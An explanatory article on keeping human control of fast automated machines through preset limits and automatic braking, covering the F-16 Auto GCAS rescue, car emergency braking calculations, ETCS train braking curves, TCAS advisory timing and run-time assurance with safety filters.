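# Human control of fast automated systems through preset limits and automatic braking

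## The problem of machines that act faster than their operators

Preset limits and automatic braking let people keep control of machines that move too fast for a person to direct at every moment. The people responsible for such a machine decide in advance what it may do without approval, which measured conditions will make it brake, climb or stop automatically, and who may override it when it does. Many cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB). Trains on equipped lines run under the European Train Control System (ETCS), which brakes if the driver does not. Stock exchanges set price limits and trading halts. F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The subject lies between control engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and writers on artificial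 intelligence have recently taken it up.

In May 2016 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot from an allied air force who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. He and his instructor were practising air combat against each other in separate F-16s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the turn at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity; The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives a peak of 8.4 g. With its engine in full afterburner, the student's aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automated voice warned "altitude, altitude" at about 11,000 feet. According to Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot*, the instructor, watching from his own aircraft,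 radioed "two, recover" at 12,320 feet, again two seconds later at 10,800 feet, and a third time just under two seconds after that. At the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The student later described the flight to the people who had tested the system. He remembers starting the turn and then waking to the word "recover", according to the Air Force's account, Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and began to pull up, but the automatic manoeuvre had already started. The pilots' association AOPA estimates that he needed perhaps thirty seconds to bring the aircraft under control. It dates the flight to 6 May, while the Air Force gives 5 May.

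### The time budget

To escape a danger, a person or a machine must sense it, decide what to do and act, and all of this has to be over before the harm arrives. Write *s*, *d* and *a* for the time that sensing, deciding and acting take, and *T* for the time between the first usable sign of danger and the harm itself. Then the escape succeeds only if

*s* + *d* + *a* < *T*

The acting time *a* includes the manoeuvre, which alertness cannot shorten because a car needs a certain distance to stop and an aircraft needs a certain height to pull out of a dive. The *time budget* is *T* minus the time the manoeuvre takes. It runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment at which action still helps.

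Over Arizona, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, and little more than three seconds later it would have had no height left in which to pull up. The instructor sensed the danger and decided on the remedy in time, but he could not act on it because his only control over the other aircraft was a radio call to its unconscious pilot.

A car in town leaves even less time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres a second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop. That leaves 13 metres, or just under one second, in which to start braking. A driver who is watching the road might not reach the brake in that time. Waiting for the driver to approve a computer's decision to brake would use up most of it.

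When two airliners are on converging paths, TCAS, the airliner system that warns of other aircraft, first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If necessary, it then issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) puts the traffic advisory at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and the resolution advisory at 15 to 35 seconds. The UK aviation regulator's guidance, the CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, explains that these thresholds measure time to the closest approach rather than distance, and that they increase with altitude. Fifteen seconds is enough for a pilot to fly a climb but hardly enough for two crews and a controller to work out which aircraft should climb, so TCAS makes that choice and the pilot carries it out.

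A fast train needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. At 300 kilometres an hour, a train that loses half a metre a second of speed every second takes almost three minutes and about seven kilometres to stop. The driver has plenty of time to brake if told of the stopping point long before it comes into view. ETCS provides this notice in the cab. According to *Braking curves*, a page by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), the on-board computer predicts how the train's speed will fall under braking, and commands the brakes if the train would otherwise exceed its speed or distance limits. The driver has a chance to brake first, however. The diagrams in ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2022) include an indication to the driver before the permitted speed starts to drop and, if the train is then going too fast, some additional time to prevent the automatic braking.

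Electronic markets are at the other extreme, since trading programs respond to one another in thousandths of a second or less. A trader can switch off a program that has been misbehaving for a minute, but by then it may have sent thousands of orders, too quickly for the trader to approve each one. Of the four cases, only the train gives a person time to make each decision, while the airliner gives a person time to carry one out. In the car and the market, the system has to act on a rule that somebody wrote earlier.

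### Supervisory control

Engineers call the human share of such arrangements *supervisory control*, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided this activity into five roles, which Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Work Behind Delegation*. In *planning*, the supervisor gets to know the process and the machine and sets the goals, constraints and general strategy. In *teaching*, the supervisor turns the plan into instructions that the machine can execute. While the machine runs, the supervisor *monitors* it and, where necessary, *intervenes* by revising the instructions or taking more direct control. Revising the instructions during the task takes the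 supervisor straight back to teaching. In *learning*, the supervisor reviews what happened in order to improve the next plan.

Sheridan's short text *Automation* lists six steps rather than five, because it treats diagnosing a problem as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The longer list is more informative for fast machines because diagnosis takes time. A supervisor who notices a problem before knowing what it is has already used part of the time available to respond.

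Nearly all the supervision of the Arizona flight took place on the ground. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory had spent nearly three decades developing Auto GCAS. In Sheridan's terms, that work was planning and teaching, because they decided what the aircraft should do near the ground and put the decision into software and terrain data. During the dive, the software did the monitoring and intervening. The learning takes place at Edwards Air Force Base, where, Thuloweit reports, the test squadron also tries out fixes for problems found in the field. The student's part was a checklist item, which was to make sure before takeoff that the system was on.

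*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) finds that wherever automation grows, supervision shifts from monitoring a process as it runs to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. The more a process runs by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without giving up the benefit of automating it. Monitoring is also the role people perform worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to oddities.

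Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that control of an automated system requires either a person judging in real time or a prior definition of what the system may and may not do. When there is too little time for a person to judge, the prior definition, in the form of preset limits, has to suffice. People still make the decision, but they make it months or years ahead, for a whole class of situations. This lets engineers test a braking rule, debate its margins and correct it, which a driver cannot do in one second. But the engineers have never seen the particular street or the particular pedestrian. Manheim and Homewood therefore hold that limits can work without human oversight only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and scenarios. Designers do this routinely for components such as a fuel injector pump, which also runs too fast for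 anyone to oversee. Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains what the system can do.

The decision may also pass from one person to another. A pilot who pulls up by hand chooses how hard to pull, whereas Auto GCAS pulls up at a nominal 5 g chosen by its designers.

### In, on and out of the loop

A control loop is the cycle in which a machine measures something, computes a response, acts and measures again. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) collects the usual meanings of the terms for a person's position in relation to this loop. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the machine's cycle. A human *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when necessary. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine runs without human input or intervention. Some writers add a human *in command*, who determines what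 the system does at a high level.

These phrases are less precise than they sound. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that placing a human in, on or next to the loop conveys little about the actual control or oversight. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish a set-up they call trivial monitoring, in which the person can only stop the machine, though many people would still describe it as having a human on the loop. Which label applies can also change from one second to the next. The student over Arizona was in the loop while he flew the turn and out of it during the pull-up. The engineers who had written the rule for the pull-up took no part in either, yet they determined how the flight ended. Baum and colleagues mention a recent proposal to call the engineers' position *over* the loop, because it gives power over a system's goals and constraints rather than its individual actions.

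Automation can also be classified by how much of the work the machine does. In 1978 Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank proposed ten levels, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) treats this scale as the first taxonomy of its kind. The middle levels are the most relevant to the time budget. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Both levels require a time budget long enough for the person to respond. If it is too short, level six amounts to level seven, at which the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards.

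A single scale of automation cannot show that a machine does one part of a job and leaves another to the operator. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The voice that called "altitude" in the F-16 automates the first two and leaves the rest to the pilot. TCAS automates the first three, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Auto GCAS automates all four, but only for the few seconds in which it is active. This division makes it easier to see which function has used up the time. The student could no longer carry out any action, so a better warning would not have helped. A crew that sees another aircraft but cannot tell whether to climb or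 descend needs help only with selecting a decision.

### The parts of the arrangement

Systems as different as a train and a trading program share a few parts. One is the *operating limits*, the bounds people set in advance within which the machine may act without approval. These limits can apply whether a person or a program controls the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safety monitor like Auto GCAS works the same way in both cases.

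An *intervention* is the automatic action itself, such as braking or pulling up. It takes the system to a *fallback*, a simple manoeuvre or state that the designers have planned for when normal operation is no longer safe. For a car this is usually a standstill. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the fallback of Auto GCAS is a climb with the wings level. A fallback can use only the controls that the machine can move. The Aviationist points out that Auto GCAS cannot control the throttle, so it may be unable to make the best recovery when that would need less power. The student's engine was in full afterburner, but the pull-up still worked.

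An *override* is an action by which the person cancels or overpowers an intervention, or the machine overpowers the person. Arizona was an easy case because the pilot was unconscious and wasn't trying to fly the aircraft anywhere else. Most pilots near the ground are awake and may be flying low on purpose. Mark Skoog, a NASA project manager quoted by AOPA, says there was a good deal of initial resistance to Auto GCAS among pilots, but that their opinion reversed within weeks of its introduction.

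A conscious pilot's experience of the system depends mostly on its *trigger condition*, the measured state at which it intervenes by itself. Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain ahead and pulls up when the two touch. If the designers set that profile too high, the system takes control from pilots who are flying low on purpose and can see the ground clearly, and if they set it too low, the pull-up starts too late to prevent a crash.

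## Calculating the last moment to act

Designers find a trigger condition by working backwards from the harm. They add the distance the escape manoeuvre needs to the distance the vehicle covers before the manoeuvre takes effect, which gives the last point at which the machine can act in time. They then choose where to put the trigger based on how much of the remaining time they want to leave to the person. A car heading for an obstacle is the simplest case because it moves along one line and can escape by stopping.

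### Stopping distance

During a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes bite, a car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of *vt*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*. This takes *v*/*a* seconds, and since the average speed over that time is half of *v*, the car covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

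Suppose the car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres a second, and the obstacle is stationary. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second, braking takes about 48 metres. A machine that needs 0.3 seconds to recognise the obstacle and build up brake pressure adds about 8 metres, for a total of about 57 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the obstacle, decide to brake and reach the pedal adds about 42 metres, for a total of about 90 metres.

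The two delays are round figures for illustration. The braking rate is slightly cautious for a dry road. UN Regulation 152, the international rule on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, defines a dry road with good adhesion as one that allows a vehicle to slow by at least 9 metres per second every second, or by the most its brakes can achieve if that is less. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the regulation.

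Engineers usually express the trigger as a time. *Time to collision* is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed at that instant, so it assumes that neither party speeds up or slows down. Dividing the stopping distance by *v* gives the time to collision at which someone or something has to react:

*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

In the example this is 2.0 seconds for the machine and 3.2 seconds for the driver. If the obstacle comes into view between 57 and 90 metres ahead, only the machine can stop the car in time. The car crosses this band in 1.2 seconds, the difference between the two delays. That time is the same at any speed, because the braking term is the same for the machine and the driver, but the band's length in metres grows with speed. If the obstacle appears closer than 57 metres, neither can avoid the collision by braking, though both can make it less severe.

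If a wet road lets the car slow by only 5 metres per second every second, the system needs 86 metres to stop the car and has to act 3.1 seconds before the collision. If it waited until 2.0 seconds before, as it could on a dry road, the car would hit the obstacle at about 61 kilometres an hour. The system therefore has to estimate the road's grip or assume a value for it, and any error in that value makes the calculated braking distance wrong. Regulation 152 states that cars cannot achieve the performance it requires in all weathers and on all roads.

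Time to collision can also be misleading when the obstacle is another moving car. If one car follows another and both are travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, their closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. If the front car then brakes hard and the rear car can brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel out, and the rear car needs a gap of *vt* to avoid a collision. That is about 7 metres with the machine's delay of 0.3 seconds and 33 metres with the driver's delay of 1.5 seconds. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, includes a test of this kind with gaps as short as 12 metres. A braking system therefore has to use the gap and the front car's deceleration as well as the time to collision.

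### Braking or steering

The calculation so far suggests that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour should start braking automatically 2.0 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Many systems brake later because a driver can often still steer round the obstacle when it is too late to stop.

A car that accelerates sideways at a steady rate *b* moves a distance *y* to the side in √(2*y*/*b*) seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, it moves 2 metres in about 0.9 seconds. Forward speed is not in the formula, so the swerve takes as long at 100 kilometres an hour as at 30. By this calculation, a driver at 100 kilometres an hour who is ready to steer could wait until the obstacle is about 25 metres away, roughly half the distance needed for braking. A real swerve takes somewhat longer, since the driver has to turn the wheel and then straighten the car.

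A designer who wants to leave the driver every chance to steer could therefore delay braking until 0.9 seconds before the collision. At low speed the car would still stop in time. The machine needs 0.3 + *v*/16 seconds to stop the car, which is less than 0.9 seconds at any speed up to about 34 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, the last moment for braking comes before the last moment for steering. The table uses the same assumptions.

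| Speed | Machine must react at | Driver must react at | Impact speed if the machine waits until 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m (0.8 s) | 17 m (2.0 s) | None, the car stops |
| 50 km/h | 16 m (1.2 s) | 33 m (2.4 s) | 28 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 29 m (1.5 s) | 53 m (2.7 s) | 50 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 57 m (2.0 s) | 90 m (3.2 s) | 81 km/h |

If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and its system waits to brake, the car hits the obstacle at about 81. If the system prepared the brakes in advance so that they took hold at exactly 0.9 seconds, the car would still hit at about 70. Slowing from 100 to 81 removes about a third of the car's kinetic energy, because that energy depends on the square of the speed, but it does not prevent the crash.

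One reason to delay automatic braking is that the driver may have a better plan. Someone about to overtake often closes in on the car ahead before pulling out, and a sudden stop then would be a nuisance. Hard braking also uses up grip that the tyres need for turning, so it can spoil a swerve that would have worked. But the drivers who most need the system have not seen the obstacle at all, so leaving them time to steer doesn't help them. The system can only infer which kind of driver it has from signs such as a turn of the wheel or a foot on the accelerator, and check whether there is free road beside the obstacle. If a lorry occupies the next lane, the driver cannot swerve that way, so braking early has little disadvantage.

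This question came up when experts drafted the UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' index of the working papers, *UN Regulation No. 152*, includes a December 2019 presentation by BASt, Germany's highway research institute, titled "Braking at the Point of No Return". American regulators do not specify when the brakes should come on, but NHTSA requires the car to avoid touching the target in tests at up to 100 kilometres an hour. A system that waits until the last chance to steer clear could not meet that requirement.

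A third possibility is automated evasive steering, which *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes as steering the car back to safety in an emergency. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, such a system could wait until about 1.2 seconds before the collision at any speed. But it would have to verify that the road beside the obstacle was clear, because steering, unlike braking, takes the car out of its lane.

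### The stages of automatic emergency braking

AEB can respond in stages rather than at a single moment. It usually warns the driver first, may then brake partially, and brakes fully if a collision is still imminent. Regulation 152 describes a system that warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. An older European rule, which Eurlexa (2022) reproduces, divides the sequence into a "collision warning phase" and an "emergency braking phase" that follows directly.

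The warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to act. In the example at 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds has to hear it at least 3.2 seconds before the collision. The machine could wait another 1.2 seconds and still stop the car by itself. The warning therefore requires predicting further ahead than the braking does. More of the predicted dangers will resolve themselves, but a mistaken warning harms the driver much less than a mistaken full stop.

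Sometimes a warning cannot come early enough for the driver to stop. The pedestrian in the earlier example was only 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour. A driver with a delay of 1.5 seconds would need 33 metres to stop. The machine needs 16 metres, so it could sound a warning at once, wait 0.6 seconds for the driver to brake or steer, and still stop in time.

Partial braking is a compromise between acting early and acting late. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 2.0 seconds from a collision, and its brakes can take effect immediately. If it brakes fully, it stops about 7 metres short of the obstacle. If it does nothing for one second and then brakes fully, it hits at about 65 kilometres an hour. If it brakes at half strength for that second instead, it hits at about 34. A driver who already had the situation under control would feel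 an unwelcome jolt and lose 14 kilometres an hour from the second of half braking. The jolt also serves as a warning that even a distracted driver will notice, and the system can cancel the braking if the driver steers away.

Full braking is the last stage. The *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2019) from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, defines AEB as braking that the vehicle applies automatically when it detects a likely collision, to reduce its speed and "potentially avoid" the collision. Under this definition, a system that cuts the impact speed from 100 kilometres an hour to 50 has worked, even though the cars still collide. de Winter and colleagues classify AEB as traded control, in which the person and the machine perform the task at different times. The person usually decides when to hand over, for example by pressing a button, but in an emergency the automation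 switches itself on and overrides the person.

### ETCS braking curves

Trains cannot steer around obstacles, so their designers only have to consider braking. But trains need much longer distances to stop, and the strength of their brakes varies with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. ETCS handles this by calculating backwards from the point where the train must have stopped or slowed down.

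Equipment on the track sends this target to the train. The on-board computer works out the *emergency brake deceleration curve*, which gives, for each point on the track, the highest speed from which the emergency brake can still slow the train in time. If the deceleration *a* were constant, the highest speed at a distance *d* from a stopping point would be √(2*ad*), which comes from rearranging the braking part of the stopping formula. In practice, deceleration varies with the train's speed and the slope of the line, so ERA describes the curve as a series of connected arcs, each with its own deceleration.

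The computer assumes that the train will brake less strongly than its nominal deceleration. It multiplies the nominal value by one factor for the variation between brakings on dry rails and by another for the loss of grip on wet ones, and then adjusts for the slope. In ERA's example of a train at 300 kilometres an hour, the dry factor is about 0.8, low enough that only one emergency braking in a billion on dry rails should be weaker than the resulting value. The wet factor is 0.893. If the brakes nominally slow the train by 1.1 metres a second every second, the two factors reduce this to about 0.8, and a downhill slope of one in a hundred reduces it to about 0.7. The braking distance then grows from 3.2 kilometres to about 5. ETCS therefore commands the brakes earlier, although most trains on most days would stop well short of the target.

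The emergency brake also needs time to build up force. The computer therefore calculates a point before the curve, called the *emergency brake intervention limit*, and commands the brake once the train passes it, whatever the driver does. To calculate the limit, it assumes that the train is going somewhat faster than the instruments show and that, if the train is speeding up, it will keep doing so until the brake takes hold. In the example, the build-up takes 2.5 seconds, or 208 metres at full speed.

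All the other limits lie before this one. A train approaching a stop at constant speed meets them in the following order:

- At the *indication limit*, the display invites the driver to brake.
- At the *permitted speed limit*, the train starts to exceed the speed that the display allows.
- At the *warning limit*, the driver hears an additional alarm.
- At the *service brake intervention limit*, the computer applies the ordinary brake in full. This limit is optional. It comes early enough for the ordinary brake to take effect before the train reaches the emergency limit, and it spares the train and the track the damage that frequent emergency braking can do.
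- At the *emergency brake intervention limit*, the computer applies the emergency brake.

For passenger trains, the specification fixes the time between indication and permitted speed at 9 seconds, and allows another 4 seconds before automatic braking. At 300 kilometres an hour, the train covers 750 metres in the first interval and 333 in the second, together about a seventh of the 7,513 metres from the indication to the stopping point. These times are generous compared with the second or two a car driver has to react, and they let an attentive driver do all the braking without ETCS intervening.

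Several times a second, the computer uses the train's current speed to calculate one location for each limit and checks whether the train has reached it. It never draws the whole curve of permitted speed, which people call a braking curve.

The total distance depends heavily on the delay, which is longer for heavier trains. ERA gives a total distance of 2,107 metres for a three-coach passenger train at 160 kilometres an hour, and 2,189 metres for a 600-metre freight train at 100 kilometres an hour. The freight train's emergency brake takes 12.8 seconds to build up, compared with 3.5 seconds on the passenger train. Its ordinary brake is also slow, so the freight driver gets 19.7 seconds between indication and permitted speed, compared with 9 seconds for the passenger driver.

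On a line with ordinary trackside signals, every driver starts braking at the same warning signal, so trains with weaker brakes must run more slowly to stop in time. ETCS adjusts the braking point to suit each train, rather than requiring trains with weaker brakes to run more slowly. It also acts earlier than some older systems, which brake only after a train has passed a signal at danger. ERA compares those systems to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

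Intervening early reduces a line's capacity, because longer safety margins keep trains further apart. At 300 kilometres an hour, a train takes 90 seconds to cover the 7,513 metres between indication and stopping point, and it needs that much clear line ahead to run without slowing. Engineers have therefore looked for unnecessary caution in the calculation. *ETCS Braking curves* (2024), a talk by the Czech signalling company AŽD, argues that ETCS could stop assuming that the train's speed stays constant or rises before the brakes take hold, and that the build-up time is always the same. If the driver is already braking, the train will be moving more slowly when the emergency brake takes effect than the first assumption allows.

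The limits are still in the current specification. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) describes software that engineers can use to compute them for a given train and track, including stretches where the rails offer less grip. The results are only as accurate as the braking data entered for the train.

### TCAS timing

TCAS works mainly with times because two moving aircraft have no fixed stopping point from which to calculate, and the place where they might collide moves with them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's booklet on TCAS defines *tau* as the approximate number of seconds to the closest approach. It is the direct distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, divided by their closing speed in knots and multiplied by 3,600. Vertical tau is the approximate time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

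Under the basic rule, TCAS issues an advisory only when both values have fallen below the threshold for the aircraft's altitude:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Minimum distance for resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 (above ground) | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 |
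| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 |

Longer time thresholds protect more airspace but produce more unnecessary advisories. Aircraft routinely fly close together near airports, so the designers chose shorter thresholds there. TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground.

Because the thresholds are times, the distance at which TCAS responds varies with the closing speed. Two airliners approaching head-on above 20,000 feet at a closing speed of 900 knots are almost 9 nautical miles apart when 35 seconds remain. TCAS must therefore track other aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles, and it should cope with closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots. At that speed the aircraft cover the 14 miles in 42 seconds, which is enough for the full 35 seconds' warning of a resolution advisory but not the full 48 seconds of a traffic advisory.

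When aircraft close slowly, a time threshold alone can let them get too near each other before TCAS issues an advisory. If one aircraft overtakes another at a closing speed of 20 knots, a threshold of 35 seconds corresponds to a distance of only 0.19 nautical miles, or about 360 metres. A slight turn by either aircraft could bring them together before anyone had time to respond. The designers therefore added the minimum distances in the last column, which the booklet calls DMOD. During slow closure, TCAS issues the advisory at or before that distance, even if tau is still above the threshold. It likewise uses a fixed altitude difference for aircraft that are near the same level and hardly climbing or descending.

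Tau is also limited because it predicts when two aircraft will be closest but not how far apart they will be, which may be several miles. Later versions of TCAS also estimate the horizontal distance at the closest approach. According to slides the FAA presented in 2024, these versions issue no resolution advisory if that distance is sufficient.

The thresholds also have to leave the pilot time to respond. TCAS calculates whether a climb or a descent would separate the aircraft better, assuming that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds. It also assumes that the aircraft then accelerates upwards or downwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

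If the aircraft is flying level when the advisory is issued and the pilot takes the full five seconds to respond, it needs about three more seconds to reach a vertical speed of 25 feet a second. By the closest approach, it will have moved about 710 feet up or down with a threshold of 35 seconds, but only about 210 feet with a threshold of 15 seconds. TCAS's target vertical separation is 300 feet at the lowest altitudes and 600 or 700 at the highest. Near the ground, the remaining separation must therefore come from the existing altitude difference or from the other aircraft, whose own TCAS can coordinate the opposite manoeuvre.

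A pilot loses 25 feet for each further second of delay. Responding in ten seconds instead of five loses 125 of the 210 feet at low altitude, but still leaves about 585 feet at high altitude. If the situation changes and TCAS has to issue another advisory, less time remains, so it assumes the pilot will respond within two and a half seconds, pull harder and reach 2,500 feet a minute.

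## Keeping a safe way out available

A car or a train can end most emergencies by stopping, so its designers mainly have to calculate when it must start to brake. Aircraft and robots have more ways to move, and some of them cannot stop. A command that does no harm now may leave no way to avoid harm a few seconds later. Engineers therefore prepare an escape and have a computer check many times a second that it would still work.

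### States that are already lost

Hobbs and colleagues explain the idea with a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Let *x*₁ be its position, with the wall at zero, so that *x*₁ = −8 means 8 metres short of the wall. Let *x*₂ be its speed towards the wall. The controls can change this speed by at most 1 metre per second every second, in either direction. (The original example has no units, but metres and seconds make it easier to picture.)

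The only rule is that the vehicle must not hit the wall. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the vehicle is breaking no rule at that moment, which here means every position short of the wall, at any speed. A car two feet from the wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour is still in it. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid ever breaking the rule. Under full braking it needs *x*₂²/2 metres to stop, and it has −*x*₁ metres available. A vehicle moving towards the wall is therefore safe as long as

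−2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0

If *h* denotes the left-hand side, then at *x*₁ = −8 and a speed of 3, *h* is 16 − 9 = 7. The vehicle can stop in 4.5 metres, with 3.5 to spare. The highest safe speed at this position is 4. At a speed of 5, *h* is 16 − 25 = −9, and the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop but has only 8. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it will reach the wall two seconds later at 3 metres a second. A monitor that checked only the constraint set would detect no violation during those two seconds.

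The safe set depends on the available escape as well as on the rule. If worn brakes could slow the vehicle by only half a metre per second every second, it would need 9 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, and the first state would be outside the safe set too. In control theory, the *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any permissible use of the controls could achieve. Designers often settle for a smaller set because the kernel is too hard to compute for a machine with many variables. As a result, the system sometimes intervenes when the machine could still have escaped later.

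### Run-time assurance

An automatic system can keep a machine inside its safe set without controlling it the rest of the time. Engineers call this design *run-time assurance*. A simple, checked monitor watches a person or a complex controller and corrects unsafe commands. In its basic form, it repeats the following steps in every cycle of the control loop:

1. The pilot, driver or main controller issues a *desired command*.
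2. The monitor calculates the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
3. If that state lies in the safe set, the desired command goes through unchanged.
4. If it does not, the system substitutes the command that the fallback prescribes.

Whichever command reaches the brakes or control surfaces is the *actual command*.

A design that switches outright between the main controller and the fallback is called a *Simplex architecture*. If the machine starts in the safe set, it stays there for as long as the designers' assumptions hold, no matter who or what issues the desired commands. This is because any command that passes the check keeps the machine in the set. If a command fails, the fallback takes over, and the designers have already shown that the fallback never takes the machine out of the set.

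Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch, and they don't have to repeat that work when someone updates the main controller. Proving that the main controller itself is safe would be impossible for a pilot and is rarely feasible for a large neural network. This matters in commercial aviation, where designers must show that the worst failures will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. ASTM International, a standards organisation, based its standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft on the Simplex architecture. The standard provides for several fallbacks under one switch, for example to avoid other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its second version makes it possible to use filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

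They also advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can check the main controller exhaustively. The monitor adds cost and testing, and its own components can fail.

Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the desired command passes the monitor's safety check again. A *latched* system keeps using the fallback until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular position, or a person assessing the problem and resetting the system.

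The vehicle at the wall shows why a latch can be useful. In one simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, it starts from rest 1.75 metres from the wall, the desired command is always full acceleration, and the filter acts every tenth of a second. By the formula above, the filter passes this command for 1.3 seconds. The vehicle is then moving at 1.3 metres a second with about 0.9 metres left, and another tenth of a second of acceleration would make *h* negative, so the fallback brakes. After 1.1 seconds of braking, the speed is 0.2 metres a second and there is room for one more tenth of a second of acceleration. An unlatched switch would allow it and then brake again. This rapid switching, called *chatter*, wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A switch that stayed latched until the vehicle stopped would brake continuously, leaving it 6 centimetres from the wall.

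### Simulating the escape

The safe set can be written as an exact formula for the wall problem, but not for most real machines. An aircraft's state includes its position, attitude, speed and rates of turn, and methods for computing safe sets soon become unworkable as the number of variables grows.

The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the machine is running. The computer calculates the path the machine would follow if the fallback began from the state that the desired command would produce. It accepts the command only if this path breaks no rule and ends in a *backup set*, a collection of states in which the machine can safely remain. Without the second condition, a computer that simulates only twenty seconds could accept a command that leads the machine into a mountain one second later. To remain in its backup set, a car or a hovering drone can stay still in a safe place, a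 fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit.

If engineers find a large backup set in advance, the computer needs only a short simulation because the machine never has far to go to reach the set. If the set is small, the simulation has to run further ahead, which gives errors in the starting measurements more time to grow. The computer also checks only a limited number of points along the path. The machine could break a rule between two of them, so designers either space the points closely or add a margin.

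The monitor can use escape plans from an unverified planner because it tests each plan before relying on it. If the planner fails to produce a new plan that passes, the machine follows the last approved plan until it reaches the backup set.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Full braking is a blunt response if slightly less acceleration would also have been safe. Some filters therefore look for the safe command that is closest to the desired one. They usually rely on a *control barrier function*, a measure like *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this measure may fall:

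rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

The designer chooses the function α, which is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. Far inside the safe set, *h* can fall quickly, but at the edge it cannot fall.

In the wall example, *h* changes at a rate of −2*x*₂(1 + *u*), where *u* is the acceleration. If the designer chooses α(*h*) = *h*, the condition for a vehicle moving towards the wall becomes

*u* ≤ *h*/(2*x*₂) − 1

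Suppose the driver demands full acceleration at 8 metres from the wall. The table shows what the filter would pass on at different speeds.

| Speed | *h* | Desired acceleration | Actual acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

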